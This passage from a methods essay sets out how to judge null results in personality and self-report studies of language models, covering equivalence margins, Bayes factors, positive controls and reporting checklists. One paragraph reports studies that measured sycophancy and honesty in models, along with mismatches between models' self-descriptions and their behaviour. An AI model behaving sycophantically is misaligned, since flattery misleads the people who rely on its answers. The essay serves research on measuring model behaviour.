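When neither theory nor practical considerations set the margin, Lakens proposes using the smallest effect that the researchers have the resources to detect. This convention from human research works badly for models. A model can answer a questionnaire 100,000 times cheaply, which would make the margin tiny for reasons unrelated to which effects matter. In a study limited to 25 models, the same rule would give a margin of about .55 for a correlation, so a null result would rule out only very strong correlations.

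Researchers also often express the margin as a multiple of the standard deviation, but this makes the margin wider in noisier studies, so larger effects can count as absent. In the invented study, a margin of two-thirds of the standard deviation of the differences is 0.20. If the scores had varied twice as much between wordings, the margin would have been 0.40. Stating the margin in points on the questionnaire's own scale is safer.

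### What the design could have detected

The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that a study design would detect with a stated probability, usually 80%. For the ordinary paired test at the 5% level with a standard deviation of 0.30, it is about 0.20 with 20 wordings and 0.50 with five. A researcher who can test only five wordings should know before starting that the study will probably miss a difference of 0.20.

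A non-significant result does not rule out every effect above the minimum detectable effect, which describes the design rather than the data. Only the interval shows which effects the data exclude. If the mean difference over 20 wordings had been 0.12, the p-value would have been .09 and the minimum detectable effect still 0.20, but the 90% interval would have extended to 0.24.

Planning an equivalence test needs a slightly different calculation. If the true difference is zero, the approximate number of wordings for 80% power is

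n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × s²/Δ²

which gives 19.3 for the invented study. Halving the margin to 0.10 would raise this to about 77. The assumption of a zero difference is optimistic, too. If the true difference were 0.10, which is well inside the margin of 0.20, a study with 20 wordings would establish equivalence only about 40% of the time.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), a study of biases that models don't mention in their reasoning, reports both minimum detectable effects and 95% intervals. With 766 to 2,500 pairs of inputs per concept, its intervals averaged 5.7 percentage points wide and its effects averaged 3.4 points. The intervals include zero for 17 of the 52 biases it counts as detected, probably because the interval method treats the two inputs in a pair as unrelated, while the significance test compares answers within pairs. In a study claiming equivalence, intervals that ignore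 the pairing could be too wide to support a null result that the paired data do support.

### Bayes factors

The Bayes factor BF₀₁ compares the two possibilities more directly. It is the probability of the data if there is no effect, divided by their probability if there is one. As *Replication of null results* explains, a value well above 1 is evidence of absence, a value well below 1 is evidence of an effect, and a value near 1 means that the data hardly distinguish the two.

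To calculate a Bayes factor, researchers must say how large the effect would probably be if it existed. Suppose they describe possible effects in the invented study with a normal distribution centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.20. The Bayes factor is then about 2.7 with 20 wordings and 1.7 with five, so both results favour the null only mildly. If they widen the standard deviation to 0.50, the values rise to 6.3 and 3.7, because the alternative now puts more probability on large effects that didn't occur. A vague alternative can therefore make even the five-wording study look like reasonable evidence for the null. Researchers need to justify the alternative as carefully as they would an equivalence margin, and a collapsed readout would mislead them just as badly with either method.

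### What counts as one observation

The invented study has a sample size of 20 because it used 20 wordings. Sampling each model 1,000 times with one wording would have made the sample look far larger. In the extraversion example, the difference between single sampled runs of the two models had a standard error of about 0.40, and 1,000 runs would reduce that to 0.013. But the difference varies across wordings with a standard deviation of 0.30, so one wording could easily give 0.34 and another −0.26. Repeating either one 1,000 times would produce a very narrow interval around the difference for that wording alone. A longer questionnaire has the same limitation, since 300 items under one instruction all share that instruction's effect on the answers.

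Schwager and colleagues measured how much a model's answers differ between prompts that mean the same thing. They combined five versions each of the persona description, the instruction, the item and the option symbols, mostly taken or adapted from published research, into 625 prompts for each item and persona. For each pair of prompts, they calculated how far probability would have to move along the answer scale to turn one distribution of answers into the other. On a Big Five questionnaire, the 13 models' average distances ranged from 0.50 to 1.05 steps on a five-point scale. These distances are large compared with a margin of 0.20, although shifts on different items can partly cancel in a trait score.

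They also compared the influence of these rewordings with that of five personas, the only part of the prompt that was supposed to change the answers. The artifact share is the variation explained by the four rewordings, divided by the variation explained by the rewordings and the personas together. It was above 50% for many items, meaning that the rewordings affected those answers more than the personas did. Personas had more influence in larger models, but some items still had a share above 50% at 14 billion parameters.

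The artifact share depends partly on the study's design. It compares the combined variation from four kinds of rewording with the variation from one kind of meaningful change, and it would have been lower if the personas had differed more in personality. It also leaves out interactions between the parts of the prompt, which accounted for much of the total variation. Since all 13 models are small and open, the percentages may not apply to leading models. Still, the results show convincingly that a researcher can't assume one wording represents the rest.

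The choice of wordings matters as well as their number. If the invented study's 20 prompts differed only in how they paraphrased the items, the study wouldn't test changes to the instruction or the option symbols, which usually changed the answers more than paraphrasing did in Schwager and colleagues' tests. Combining four instructions with five sets of symbols also gives 20 prompts, but they aren't 20 independent observations because they share parts. Writing a new instruction for each prompt and varying the rest at random comes closer to independence.

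What a study should count depends on its claim:

| Claim | Unit to count | What does not add to the sample |
|---|---|---|
| These two models differ in conscientiousness by less than 0.20 | Prompt wordings | Repeated samples of one wording |
| Training on extraverted dialogue does not change conscientiousness | Separate training runs | More wordings for one trained model |
| Self-report is unrelated to behaviour across models | Models, preferably from different developers | Runs, personas or temperatures within one model |

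The hypothetical study trained one model once, so its evidence that the effect is negligible applies only to that model before and after that training run. Testing more wordings wouldn't show what a second training run would do.

*CurveShift* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a programming study, illustrates how the conclusion can depend on which unit is resampled. It tested whether models released after September 2024 solve hard problems more often than their results on easier ones would predict. With 66 models and 1,055 problems, the estimated gain was 0.40 in log-odds. The 95% interval was 0.16 to 0.67 when resampling problems and 0.09 to 0.60 when resampling models. Resampling the 11 model families gave an interval of −0.25 to 0.73, without the small correction applied to the other two intervals. The data therefore support a claim about new problems but leave open whether the gain would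 appear in an unseen family.

Meng and colleagues also show that repeated attempts can add little information. Older models had tried each problem ten times. On hard problems, they succeeded in 3.8% of attempts and solved 7.0% of these problems at least once, compared with 19.6% in a simulation with independent attempts. The correlation between attempts at the same problem was about .51, which makes ten attempts equivalent to roughly 1.8 independent ones for estimating a success rate.

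### A narrow interval around the wrong value

An interval shows how much an estimate varies, but not whether the analysis removed the effect before estimating it. Meng and colleagues found this problem in an approach they had considered. The approach fits a statistical model that gives each language model an ability, and each problem a difficulty and a discrimination (how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones). If newer language models have an extra advantage on hard problems, they should do better on them than the statistical model predicts.

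To test this approach, Meng and colleagues simulated data with a true advantage of 0.5 in log-odds. The approach recovered only 0.016 because the fitted model had already accounted for the advantage by rating the newer models as more able and the hard problems as easier and more discriminating. They warn that the interval around such an estimate can be narrow because the bias is systematic. An equivalence test would then have supported calling the effect absent, even though the analysis had missed 97% of it.

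They nearly made a similar mistake with their real data. When they gave every model and problem equal weight regardless of the number of attempts, the estimated gain on hard problems vanished (−0.05), and they initially took this as evidence against a gain. Simulations then showed that this method returns −0.09 when the true effect is 0.45, whereas their preferred method returns 0.50.

A personality study could lose an effect in the same way. Suppose researchers try to remove response bias by subtracting each model's average over all five traits from its trait scores. If training had raised all five traits by 0.5, the corrected difference would be zero under every wording. To check for this, they can add a known difference to the fine-tuned model's answers and rerun the whole analysis. In the invented study, adding 0.20 should produce an estimate of about 0.24.

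### Nulls about self-report and behaviour

Many studies ask whether models that describe themselves as, say, cautious also behave cautiously. Such studies face an extra problem, since noise in either measure weakens the correlation between them. If reliability is the share of the variance in a score that isn't noise, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of self-report × reliability of behaviour)

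If the true correlation is .40 and both measures have a reliability of .50, the expected observed correlation is .20. With a sample of 25 models, an observed correlation must be about .40 to reach significance, so a study of that size would detect the effect only about 16% of the time. To detect it 80% of the time, a study would need about 194 models, or 47 if both measures were free of error.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* reports enough detail to apply this test. In it, Juan Manuel Contreras gave 25 models from 17 developers 300 items about typical chatbot behaviour, 30 times each. He also collected 2,500 replies to everyday prompts, and 151 people rated 300 of those replies. He weighted the repeated runs in the factor analysis so that each model counted once. The average correlation between self-report and human ratings was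 .09, with a 95% interval of −.07 to .18.

The last column below shows a rough upper limit for the true correlation, calculated by dividing the upper end of each interval by the square root of the reliability of the human ratings.

| Construct | Observed correlation | 95% interval | Reliability of ratings | Upper limit after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .18 | −.21 to .46 | .47 | .67 |
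| Deference | −.10 | −.54 to .23 | .31 | .41 |
| Guardedness | −.14 | −.49 to .16 | .62 | .20 |
| Boldness | .10 | −.33 to .47 | .50 | .66 |
| Verbosity | .40 | −.18 to .70 | .31 | None (above 1) |

If self-report needs a true correlation of at least .40 to be useful for predicting behaviour, the null for guardedness has good support. Even a more cautious standard formula puts the upper end of its interval at .27, or .34 after correction. Human ratings of guardedness also agreed with those of LLM judges (.63), so the models evidently differed in ways observers could see. The interval includes negative correlations, but those wouldn't support the idea that models describe themselves accurately.

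The results for the other four constructs are inconclusive, though the result for deference is only narrowly so. Contreras reports that the nulls for all constructs except verbosity hold after correction for unreliable ratings. This is true of the estimates, which stay between −.18 and .26, but the correction also widens their intervals. The average over the five constructs is more informative. The upper end of its interval rises from .18 to about .27 after a similar correction, so the data count against an average link of .40.

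Self-report may also be much less reliable than the high correlations between items within each construct suggest. When Contreras measured the same tendencies with short scenarios instead of agreement items, the two formats produced unrelated rankings of the models (an average correlation of −.07). If each format's scores mostly reflect the format rather than the tendency, the agreement items are a noisy measure of the tendency, and the true correlations could be higher than the table indicates.

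*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz et al., 2025) compared questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality with practical tasks. The sexism task checked for gendered language in reference letters, the racism task tested whether models recommended better-off neighbourhoods to white users than to Black ones, and the morality task scored the advice that models gave on dilemmas. Questionnaire scores didn't align with behaviour on any of the three tasks, and for sexism and racism some correlations were negative.

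Jung and colleagues tested 17 models, 16 of them from four developers. With 17 independent models, a correlation has to reach about .48 to be significant, and similar models from one developer add less information than independent ones. A correlation near zero from this study is therefore inconclusive. The strongly negative correlations are more informative, because they make a useful positive link unlikely even in a small sample. The models also often changed their answers when the researchers reversed the order of the options, so the questionnaires were unreliable in that respect.

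*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* ranks each model's traits by its questionnaire answers and by the probability it assigns to replies that express each trait, then correlates the two rankings. Across eight models, the average correlation was .26 for a 44-item Big Five questionnaire and .11 for a ten-item one. For two questionnaires on values, it was .31 and .28. Two questionnaires on the same subject correlated much more strongly with each other, at .77 for the Big Five and .74 for values.

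Five traits are very few for a rank correlation, and the results for individual models on the longer Big Five questionnaire ranged from −.50 to .90. Treating the eight models as the sample gives a 95% interval of about −.17 to .70 around the average of .26, so the study can't show that the link is absent. For the longer values questionnaire, the interval is about .10 to .52, which suggests a weak positive link. The evidence is stronger that questionnaires agree with each other better than with generated replies, because the study tested that difference directly (p = .016 for the Big Five and .004 for values). People's questionnaire scores did predict which replies they identified with, so the replies can reflect traits and values, at least in human respondents.

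In the same study, demographic persona prompts changed the model's questionnaire answers much as answers differ between demographic groups of people, but the probabilities of its replies did not change to match. Before treating the second result as a supported null, a reader would want evidence that those probabilities do change when a prompt explicitly tells the model to hold a particular value.

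Kocielnik and colleagues did find a link between behaviour and answers to questions about specific intentions. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the correlations for the card game, sycophancy and honesty averaged .40 (95% interval .37 to .43). Kocielnik and colleagues computed each correlation from runs of a single model under different temperatures, seeds and prompts, so they tested whether a model's behaviour changes along with its self-report. Contreras compared different models to test whether those with higher self-ratings behave accordingly, so the two sets of results don't contradict each other.

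The narrow interval applies only to those 11 models. Their average correlations across all four tasks ranged from −.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to .75 for Claude 4.5 Haiku, so the result for another model could be very different. For claims about models in general, Kocielnik and colleagues also resampled whole models, which is the appropriate check.

When self-report and behaviour were measured in separate conversations, the link between them disappeared for sycophancy but remained for honesty and implicit bias. For implicit bias the link was negative, with stronger intentions to avoid stereotypes going with more stereotyped answers. Reliability probably explains part of this pattern. Implicit bias was almost perfectly repeatable between conversations and honesty was partly repeatable, but a model's sycophantic behaviour in one conversation didn't predict its behaviour in another. We shouldn't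 expect a behaviour that doesn't correlate with itself to correlate with a questionnaire, so the null result for sycophancy is weak evidence about whether self-report is accurate.

The same reasoning may explain why persona prompts didn't restore the link between self-reports and behaviour. They made self-reports more consistent between conversations, but that improves the reliability of only one of the two measures. With a true correlation of .40 and both reliabilities at .50, making self-reports perfectly reliable would raise the observed correlation only from .20 to .28. If the behaviour isn't repeatable at all, the observed correlation would stay at zero.

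## Reporting the null and judging someone else's

Readers can judge a null result only if the authors report the checks behind it as well as the score. No published standard appears to cover null results in LLM psychometrics. The table below therefore combines checks from individual studies with items from more general standards, and nobody has tested the combination.

### What to report

| Check | Level | What to report | What a pass looks like | What authors can say after a failure | Possible with text alone? |
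|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option distribution | Minimum | Counts of each option by model, condition and keying, plus refusals and unusable answers | Answers vary with the content of the items, and few are missing | The model gave almost the same answer throughout, so there is no usable score | Yes |
| Response bias | Minimum | Separate means for forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, and results in both option orders | The bias leaves the score room to move, and the null holds in both orders | The score may reflect a habit of answering rather than the trait | Yes |
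| Readout | Minimum | The primary readout and fallback, fixed in advance, and the result of every readout tried | The primary readout meets the conditions set for it | The primary readout was unusable, so the verdict rests on the fallback | Yes, but the expected value needs repeated samples |
| Valid-option mass | Minimum if probabilities are available | Median and lowest mass for each model | Most of the probability falls on permitted answers in every condition | The rescaled scores describe answers the model would rarely give | No; report the share of usable replies instead |
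| Manipulation check | Minimum for studies of an intervention | Evidence from outside the questionnaire | The model changed in the intended way | The intervention may have been too weak to test the claim | Yes, with blind ratings of written replies |
| Positive control | Minimum | Scores with the trait planted, next to scores from matched negative controls | Planted scores leave the control range in the expected direction | The instrument cannot show whether the trait changed | Yes |
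| Precision | Minimum | The difference, its interval, the unit counted, and the smallest effect of interest with a reason for it | The 90% interval lies inside the margin | The data still allow an effect large enough to matter | Yes |
| Answer prior | Desirable | Answers without the item, for each model and several neutral prompts | Real items move the answers away from the prior | The answers would have been much the same without the items | Roughly, by sampling |
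| Weak and indirect doses | Desirable | The weakest planted dose that registers | A dose about as subtle as the effect in question registers | The null covers only changes as obvious as the planted ones | Yes |
| Repetition | Desirable | Results for new items, further training runs and other models | The null recurs | The result holds for these items and this model | Yes |

A null is an instrument failure if the answers collapsed, if response bias leaves the score no room to change, if no readout is usable, or if the instrument doesn't detect the positive control. Otherwise, it is inconclusive if the interval extends beyond the margin or if the authors never ran a positive control. A null is supported only if it passes every minimum check. If only the manipulation check fails, the authors can still report that this model's score didn't change.

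The split between minimum and desirable follows *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025), a checklist that separates what authors must report from what they should. The answer prior is listed as desirable rather than minimum because a positive control tests for much of the same problem. On a balanced questionnaire, planting extraversion can raise the trait score only if the model responds to what the items say.

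Precision needs its own row because a study can pass its positive controls and still be unable to detect an effect. In *Not all generalisation failures can be bought back* (2026), a physiological study of emotion and sound, the controls passed for individual participants and the analysis returned a clean null, but a later power calculation showed that 30 trials per person were too few to detect any plausible effect. The paper recommends basing this calculation on the variability of the actual measurements, because using a nominal effect size can put the required sample size off by a factor of ten.

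Hidden probabilities rule out only one check completely, valid-option mass, and make a few others more expensive.

### What the general standards cover

The closest existing model is the Registered Report, a type of article that a journal reviews and provisionally accepts before the researchers collect their data. According to the Center for Open Science's *Registered Reports* page, the journal can't withdraw its acceptance because of the results, but it can if the study fails its quality checks, departs from the protocol or has reporting problems that the authors can't resolve.

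Authors therefore have to specify outcome-neutral criteria, which are quality checks that don't depend on whether the hypothesis is true. BMC Biology's *Registered reports* gives positive controls and the absence of floor or ceiling effects as examples. *The past, present, and future of Registered Reports* (Chambers and Tzavella, 2022) also tells reviewers to look for manipulation checks and to check that any positive control judged by a statistical test has an adequate sample of its own. If the authors intend to claim that an effect is absent, reviewers should check that they have planned an equivalence or Bayesian test.

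These criteria match the minimum rows above well. But Chambers and Tzavella want quality checks to be independent of the main outcome, and on a questionnaire the option counts and the trait score come from the same answers. Researchers can reduce this problem by setting the thresholds in advance and counting the options under neutral labels, before they know which model is which.

The required strength of evidence also differs between methods. If authors use Bayes factors, BMC Biology requires a value of at least 6 in favor of either hypothesis. The invented study's conscientiousness result passes its equivalence test with 20 wordings, but its Bayes factor would reach 6 only with the wider of the two alternatives considered earlier. Authors should therefore choose the method and the alternative before they see the results.

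Ordinary journal articles in psychology follow the American Psychological Association's reporting standards. The current version for quantitative research is *Journal Article Reporting Standards for Quantitative Research in Psychology* (Appelbaum, Cooper and colleagues, 2018). Its method items for all designs include the intended and achieved sample size, how the authors determined the sample size, the rules for exclusions and missing data, and analyses of the data's distribution, but not positive controls.

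Appelbaum and colleagues also want authors to report reliability for the scores they actually analysed. This matters especially for models, because reliability measured in one model, let alone in people, may not hold for another. Jung and colleagues cite an earlier test in which an anxiety questionnaire had acceptable reliability in only six of 12 models. But a study could meet the reporting requirement with a high Cronbach's alpha even if its answers had lost half their spread.

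*The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (AERA, APA and NCME, 2014) sets a more basic requirement. Anyone who uses a test in a way that nobody has validated must justify the new use and, if necessary, collect new evidence (as quoted by the California State Personnel Board). Giving a human personality questionnaire to a language model is clearly a new use.

One kind of validity evidence in the Standards concerns response processes, meaning what respondents do to arrive at an answer. In slides on the Standards, the US National Institute of Statistical Sciences (NISS, 2015) lists the main threat to this evidence as a mismatch between the processes items should evoke and those they do evoke. A model that chooses 4 whatever the item says is an extreme example. The Standards explain why researchers should run the checks, but the rule doesn't specify how large a null study should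 be or what researchers may conclude from it.

Checklists for research with language models, by contrast, cover the technical details thoroughly but contain little about interpreting a null. The most relevant is GUIDE-LLM, which Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues (2026) introduce in *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science*. Each of its 14 items won more than two-thirds of the vote from a panel of experts. The checklist applies both to studies of models and to studies that use models as tools. Researchers have begun to use it, and *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), for example, has the checklist attached.

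The full wording of *GUIDE-LLM* covers the exact model version, the settings, the number of runs, the prompts, the handling of unusable answers, and whether the researchers revised their prompts after seeing interim results. A study of nulls should report all of this in addition to the checks in the table. One item, on whether the model received its prompts separately or in one conversation, is relevant to ceiling effects. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* cites a finding that self-reports moved towards the desirable end of the scale by up to 1.2 standard deviations as models received more items.

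GUIDE-LLM has no item for floor or ceiling effects, positive controls or evidence of absence. A researcher could complete all 14 items honestly for the invented study and still present its two scores of 3.0 as proof that training had no effect. An item on the risk that the model saw the test during training fell short of the required vote and is now optional, although this risk is serious for a famous personality questionnaire.

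Other checklists don't fill the gap. TRIPOD-LLM, summarised in *ELEVATE-GenAI* (2025), has 19 main items and 50 sub-items, but they concern health care. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) is more relevant and includes a preregistration template. It also advises authors to state which findings most need testing on other models or later versions, which is good advice for any null based on a single model.

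### A null written up well

*Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM builds from it?* (Panossian, 2026) reports a null result with unusual care. Two GPT models translated five short psychological accounts into small programs. Some prompts presented an account as connected prose, and others presented the same content as labelled instructions that stated what to hold fixed, what to change and how the output should respond. Panossian tested whether the labelled format made the two models' programs behave more alike. The study made 320 calls but counted only 16 independent units, the blocks within which a public random draw had assigned the two formats.

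Before the draw, Panossian fixed the order in which the results would be judged and what the paper could say about each outcome. If the run failed its execution checks, the paper could draw no scientific conclusion. If the run was valid but missed any criterion for support, the paper could report only that the hypothesis was not supported under those conditions, and then had to list every failed criterion and every estimate. A personality study could do the same by drafting one sentence for each possible verdict before collecting any answers.

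In the first test, which changed one input to the programs at a time, the format made almost no difference. The main measure runs from −2 to 2, and positive values mean the labelled format made the programs more alike. Panossian had set 0.15 as the smallest average that would count. The averages were 0.031 (p = .40) and −0.038 (p = .85) under two ways of scaling the outputs.

Panossian then checked for two faults that could have produced this null. The measure is a ratio, and the analysis would have recorded a zero wherever the denominator was too small, but that never happened in this test. The programs might also have failed to respond to the test inputs, leaving nothing to compare. This happened mostly in one of the five accounts, and in no account did it happen in every audit. Panossian rules out both faults as general explanations, but points out that the study had no positive control,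 so "there is no measured floor on what this instrument could have found".

That admission matters more than the two exclusions. For each output, between 68% and 96% of the recorded responses were exactly zero, so the programs usually didn't react to a change of input. A second measure, whether programs for the same account resembled each other more than programs for different accounts, was at chance. Panossian could have run both measures on pairs of programs written to behave alike, to check that the measures would detect the similarity. Without such a control the null is inconclusive, and Panossian accepts that failing to detect an effect doesn't show there is none.

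The phrase "not supported" could still mislead a reader who missed these qualifications. Each test had to pass 27 criteria under both scalings, so a real effect could easily have failed. In the second test, which changed two inputs at once, the main measure was 0.517 (p = .001) under one scaling and 0.069 (p = .03) under the other. The second value was below the 0.15 minimum, so the hypothesis failed this test too. Panossian reports both values without claiming to know which is right, and this is the best way to handle two readouts that disagree.

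The second test also shows how hard it is to follow a strict plan. Panossian had wanted to settle the validity rules early so that nobody could decide, after seeing the numbers, whether a fault was serious. One of the 13 validity checks then failed because three runs timed out and were repeated, but Panossian kept the result. This was reasonable, because the time-outs happened before the software had read any data for those runs, and all 1,280 data files later passed an integrity check. But it was still a judgement after the fact. A questionnaire study can avoid this by stating in advance how many retries it allows and which faults would invalidate the run.

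### Grading the invented study

Suppose the authors of the invented study now give both models the extraversion items under 20 prompt wordings, as they did for conscientiousness. The differences in expected-value score have a mean of 0.29 and a standard deviation of 0.30. Their results then deserve four different descriptions:

| Result | Verdict | Sample wording |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion, most probable option | Instrument failure | "Both models answered 4 on every item. The base model's score stayed at 3.0 even when a prompt told it that it was very extraverted. This score cannot show whether training changed extraversion." |
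| Extraversion, expected value, 20 wordings | An effect | "Extraversion was 0.29 points higher after training (95% interval 0.15 to 0.43). We chose this readout after the first one had failed, so the finding needs a new test." |
| Conscientiousness, 20 wordings | Supported null | "Conscientiousness changed by 0.04 points (90% interval −0.08 to 0.16). This excludes changes of 0.20 or more, the smallest we had decided would matter. The questionnaire registered conscientiousness when we planted it. The result applies to one trained model." |
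| Conscientiousness, five wordings | Inconclusive | "Conscientiousness changed by 0.04 points (90% interval −0.25 to 0.33). The data allow a change of more than 0.20 in either direction, so we cannot tell whether training affected it." |

The original claim that training did not change extraversion is wrong by the study's own data. The effect that replaces it is less certain than its interval suggests, because the readout was chosen late and the study still has no comparison between the fine-tuned model and a copy trained on neutral dialogue.

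The effect may also be too small to matter. If the authors apply the 0.20 margin to extraversion as well, the interval of 0.15 to 0.43 excludes zero but includes values below 0.20. They can report that the score rose, but not that it rose enough to matter.

### Three published nulls

The same standard works outside personality research. *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026) steered models along internal directions associated with empathy and used several automated scorers to rate the replies. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) studied how AI agents recover when a tool fails without an error message, and ran several control comparisons that found no difference. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) tested how closely models' choices follow a standard theory of rational decisions. On two tasks, it detected an effect in GPT-4o but none in Claude.

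| Study | Null | Can the instrument register a change? | How precise is the result? | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Detection != Reliable Control* | Steering leaves an empathy score flat | Only if the scorer separates replies to emotional and neutral prompts, and this is an easy test | A flat curve alone doesn't exclude a small shift | Instrument failure where the scorer fails the test; otherwise inconclusive |
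| *Outcome Monitors* | Four comparisons differ by at most 2.63 percentage points | The outcome is the number of tasks completed, which is easy to interpret | Minimum detectable effects of 17 to 19 points | Inconclusive |
| *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* | No effect in Claude on either task | It registered one in GPT-4o, but that is a different model | The paper states a minimum detectable effect and calls the nulls inconclusive | Inconclusive |

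*Detection != Reliable Control* has the best procedure of the three. If a scorer fails the positive control for one kind of empathy, the paper says so and doesn't report that scorer's null. The researchers also increased the number of neutral prompts in the control from ten to 40, because with ten it could detect only differences of about one standard deviation or more. They acknowledge that telling emotional from neutral prompts is easier than detecting the small changes that steering produces, so a scorer that passes the control may still miss those changes.

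*Outcome Monitors* may be too cautious about one of its comparisons. The observed difference was zero, with a 95% interval of −5.26 to 5.26 points. That interval implies a standard error of about 2.7 points and a minimum detectable effect of roughly 7.5, well below the 17 from the paper's simulation. The simulation may have assumed noisier data than the study obtained. If the researchers had justified a margin of 10 points in advance, the interval would have supported equivalence. Another comparison tested a warning that pointed to the fault against a general one. Its interval was −11.40 to 6.14 points, so it would have remained inconclusive at that margin.

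In the rational-choice study, finding an effect in only one of GPT-4o and Claude doesn't establish that the two models respond differently. That would take a direct comparison, with an interval around the difference. The paper makes the more modest claim that its method doesn't produce spurious effects where its own diagnostics can't resolve any.

### Objections to the standard

The most practical objection is that the checks take far more prompts than the study itself, which is true. The invented study needed 20 prompts, for ten items and two models. Using 20 wordings raises that to 400. Running six positive and negative control prompts under every wording adds 2,400, and three neutral inputs per wording add another 120. Doing everything in both option orders brings the total to 5,840, almost 300 times the original number. If the interface hides the probabilities and each prompt needs 20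 samples, the total is over 100,000.

Running several thousand short prompts on an open model costs little. Blind human ratings and extra training runs cost more, and some researchers won't be able to afford them. They can start by counting the options in the original 20 answers, which is free and enough to reject the null result for extraversion. If they stop there, they can still publish the scores, as long as they describe the result as an instrument failure. If the instrument looks sound but they can't afford a positive control, they can call the null inconclusive.

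Registered Reports give some reason to think that demanding standards don't exclude junior researchers. Chambers and Tzavella found that PhD students or postdocs were first authors on 77% of 141 submissions to four journals. This evidence is weak because it leaves out anyone the requirements discouraged from submitting.

A second worry is that the checks encourage researchers to search for an effect. Each failed check gives them a reason to try another readout, wording or set of items, and eventually one of these changes will produce an effect. The invented study looks uncomfortably like such a search, since its effect of 0.29 appeared only after the authors replaced the readout that had shown none.

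The best protection is to base every decision to replace a method on evidence that doesn't involve the effect being tested. Taking the most probable option failed because it didn't register planted extraversion, and it would have failed for the same reason if training had appeared to raise the score. Panossian's plan goes further and forbids presenting secondary results as a consolation when the main hypothesis fails. These rules reduce the problem but don't remove it, because researchers can still look harder for faults when they dislike a null result.

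Critics could also object that the standard doesn't apply to positive findings. *Detection != Reliable Control* defends requiring a positive control only for nulls, because a null result, unlike a measured effect, doesn't show that the instrument can detect anything.

This argument is right about sensitivity but doesn't justify exempting positive findings from the other checks. A score can rise because a model has started agreeing with everything, because its refusals have changed, or because any fine-tuning would raise it. Meyer and colleagues' work on response bias is mostly a warning about positive findings, since the apparent differences between models came largely from that bias. Studies that report an effect should therefore also include the option distribution, response bias, readout, valid-option mass and negative controls, but they don't need a positive control or an equivalence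 test.

Applying the checks only to nulls would also distort the literature. Chambers and Tzavella cite a comparison in which 4% of ordinary psychology articles failed to confirm their first hypothesis, against 56% of Registered Reports. Researchers may test riskier hypotheses in Registered Reports, which would explain part of the gap, but it is so large that many nulls in ordinary research probably go unpublished. If reviewers demanded seven checks for a null and none for an effect, researchers would have even less reason to submit nulls.

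Finally, authors may treat the table as a formality. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (2026) raises this concern about a checklist that authors complete for language processing conferences. A reader would learn very little from a "yes" beside "positive control". Authors should report the planted and control scores so that a reader who disagrees with their threshold can apply a different one.
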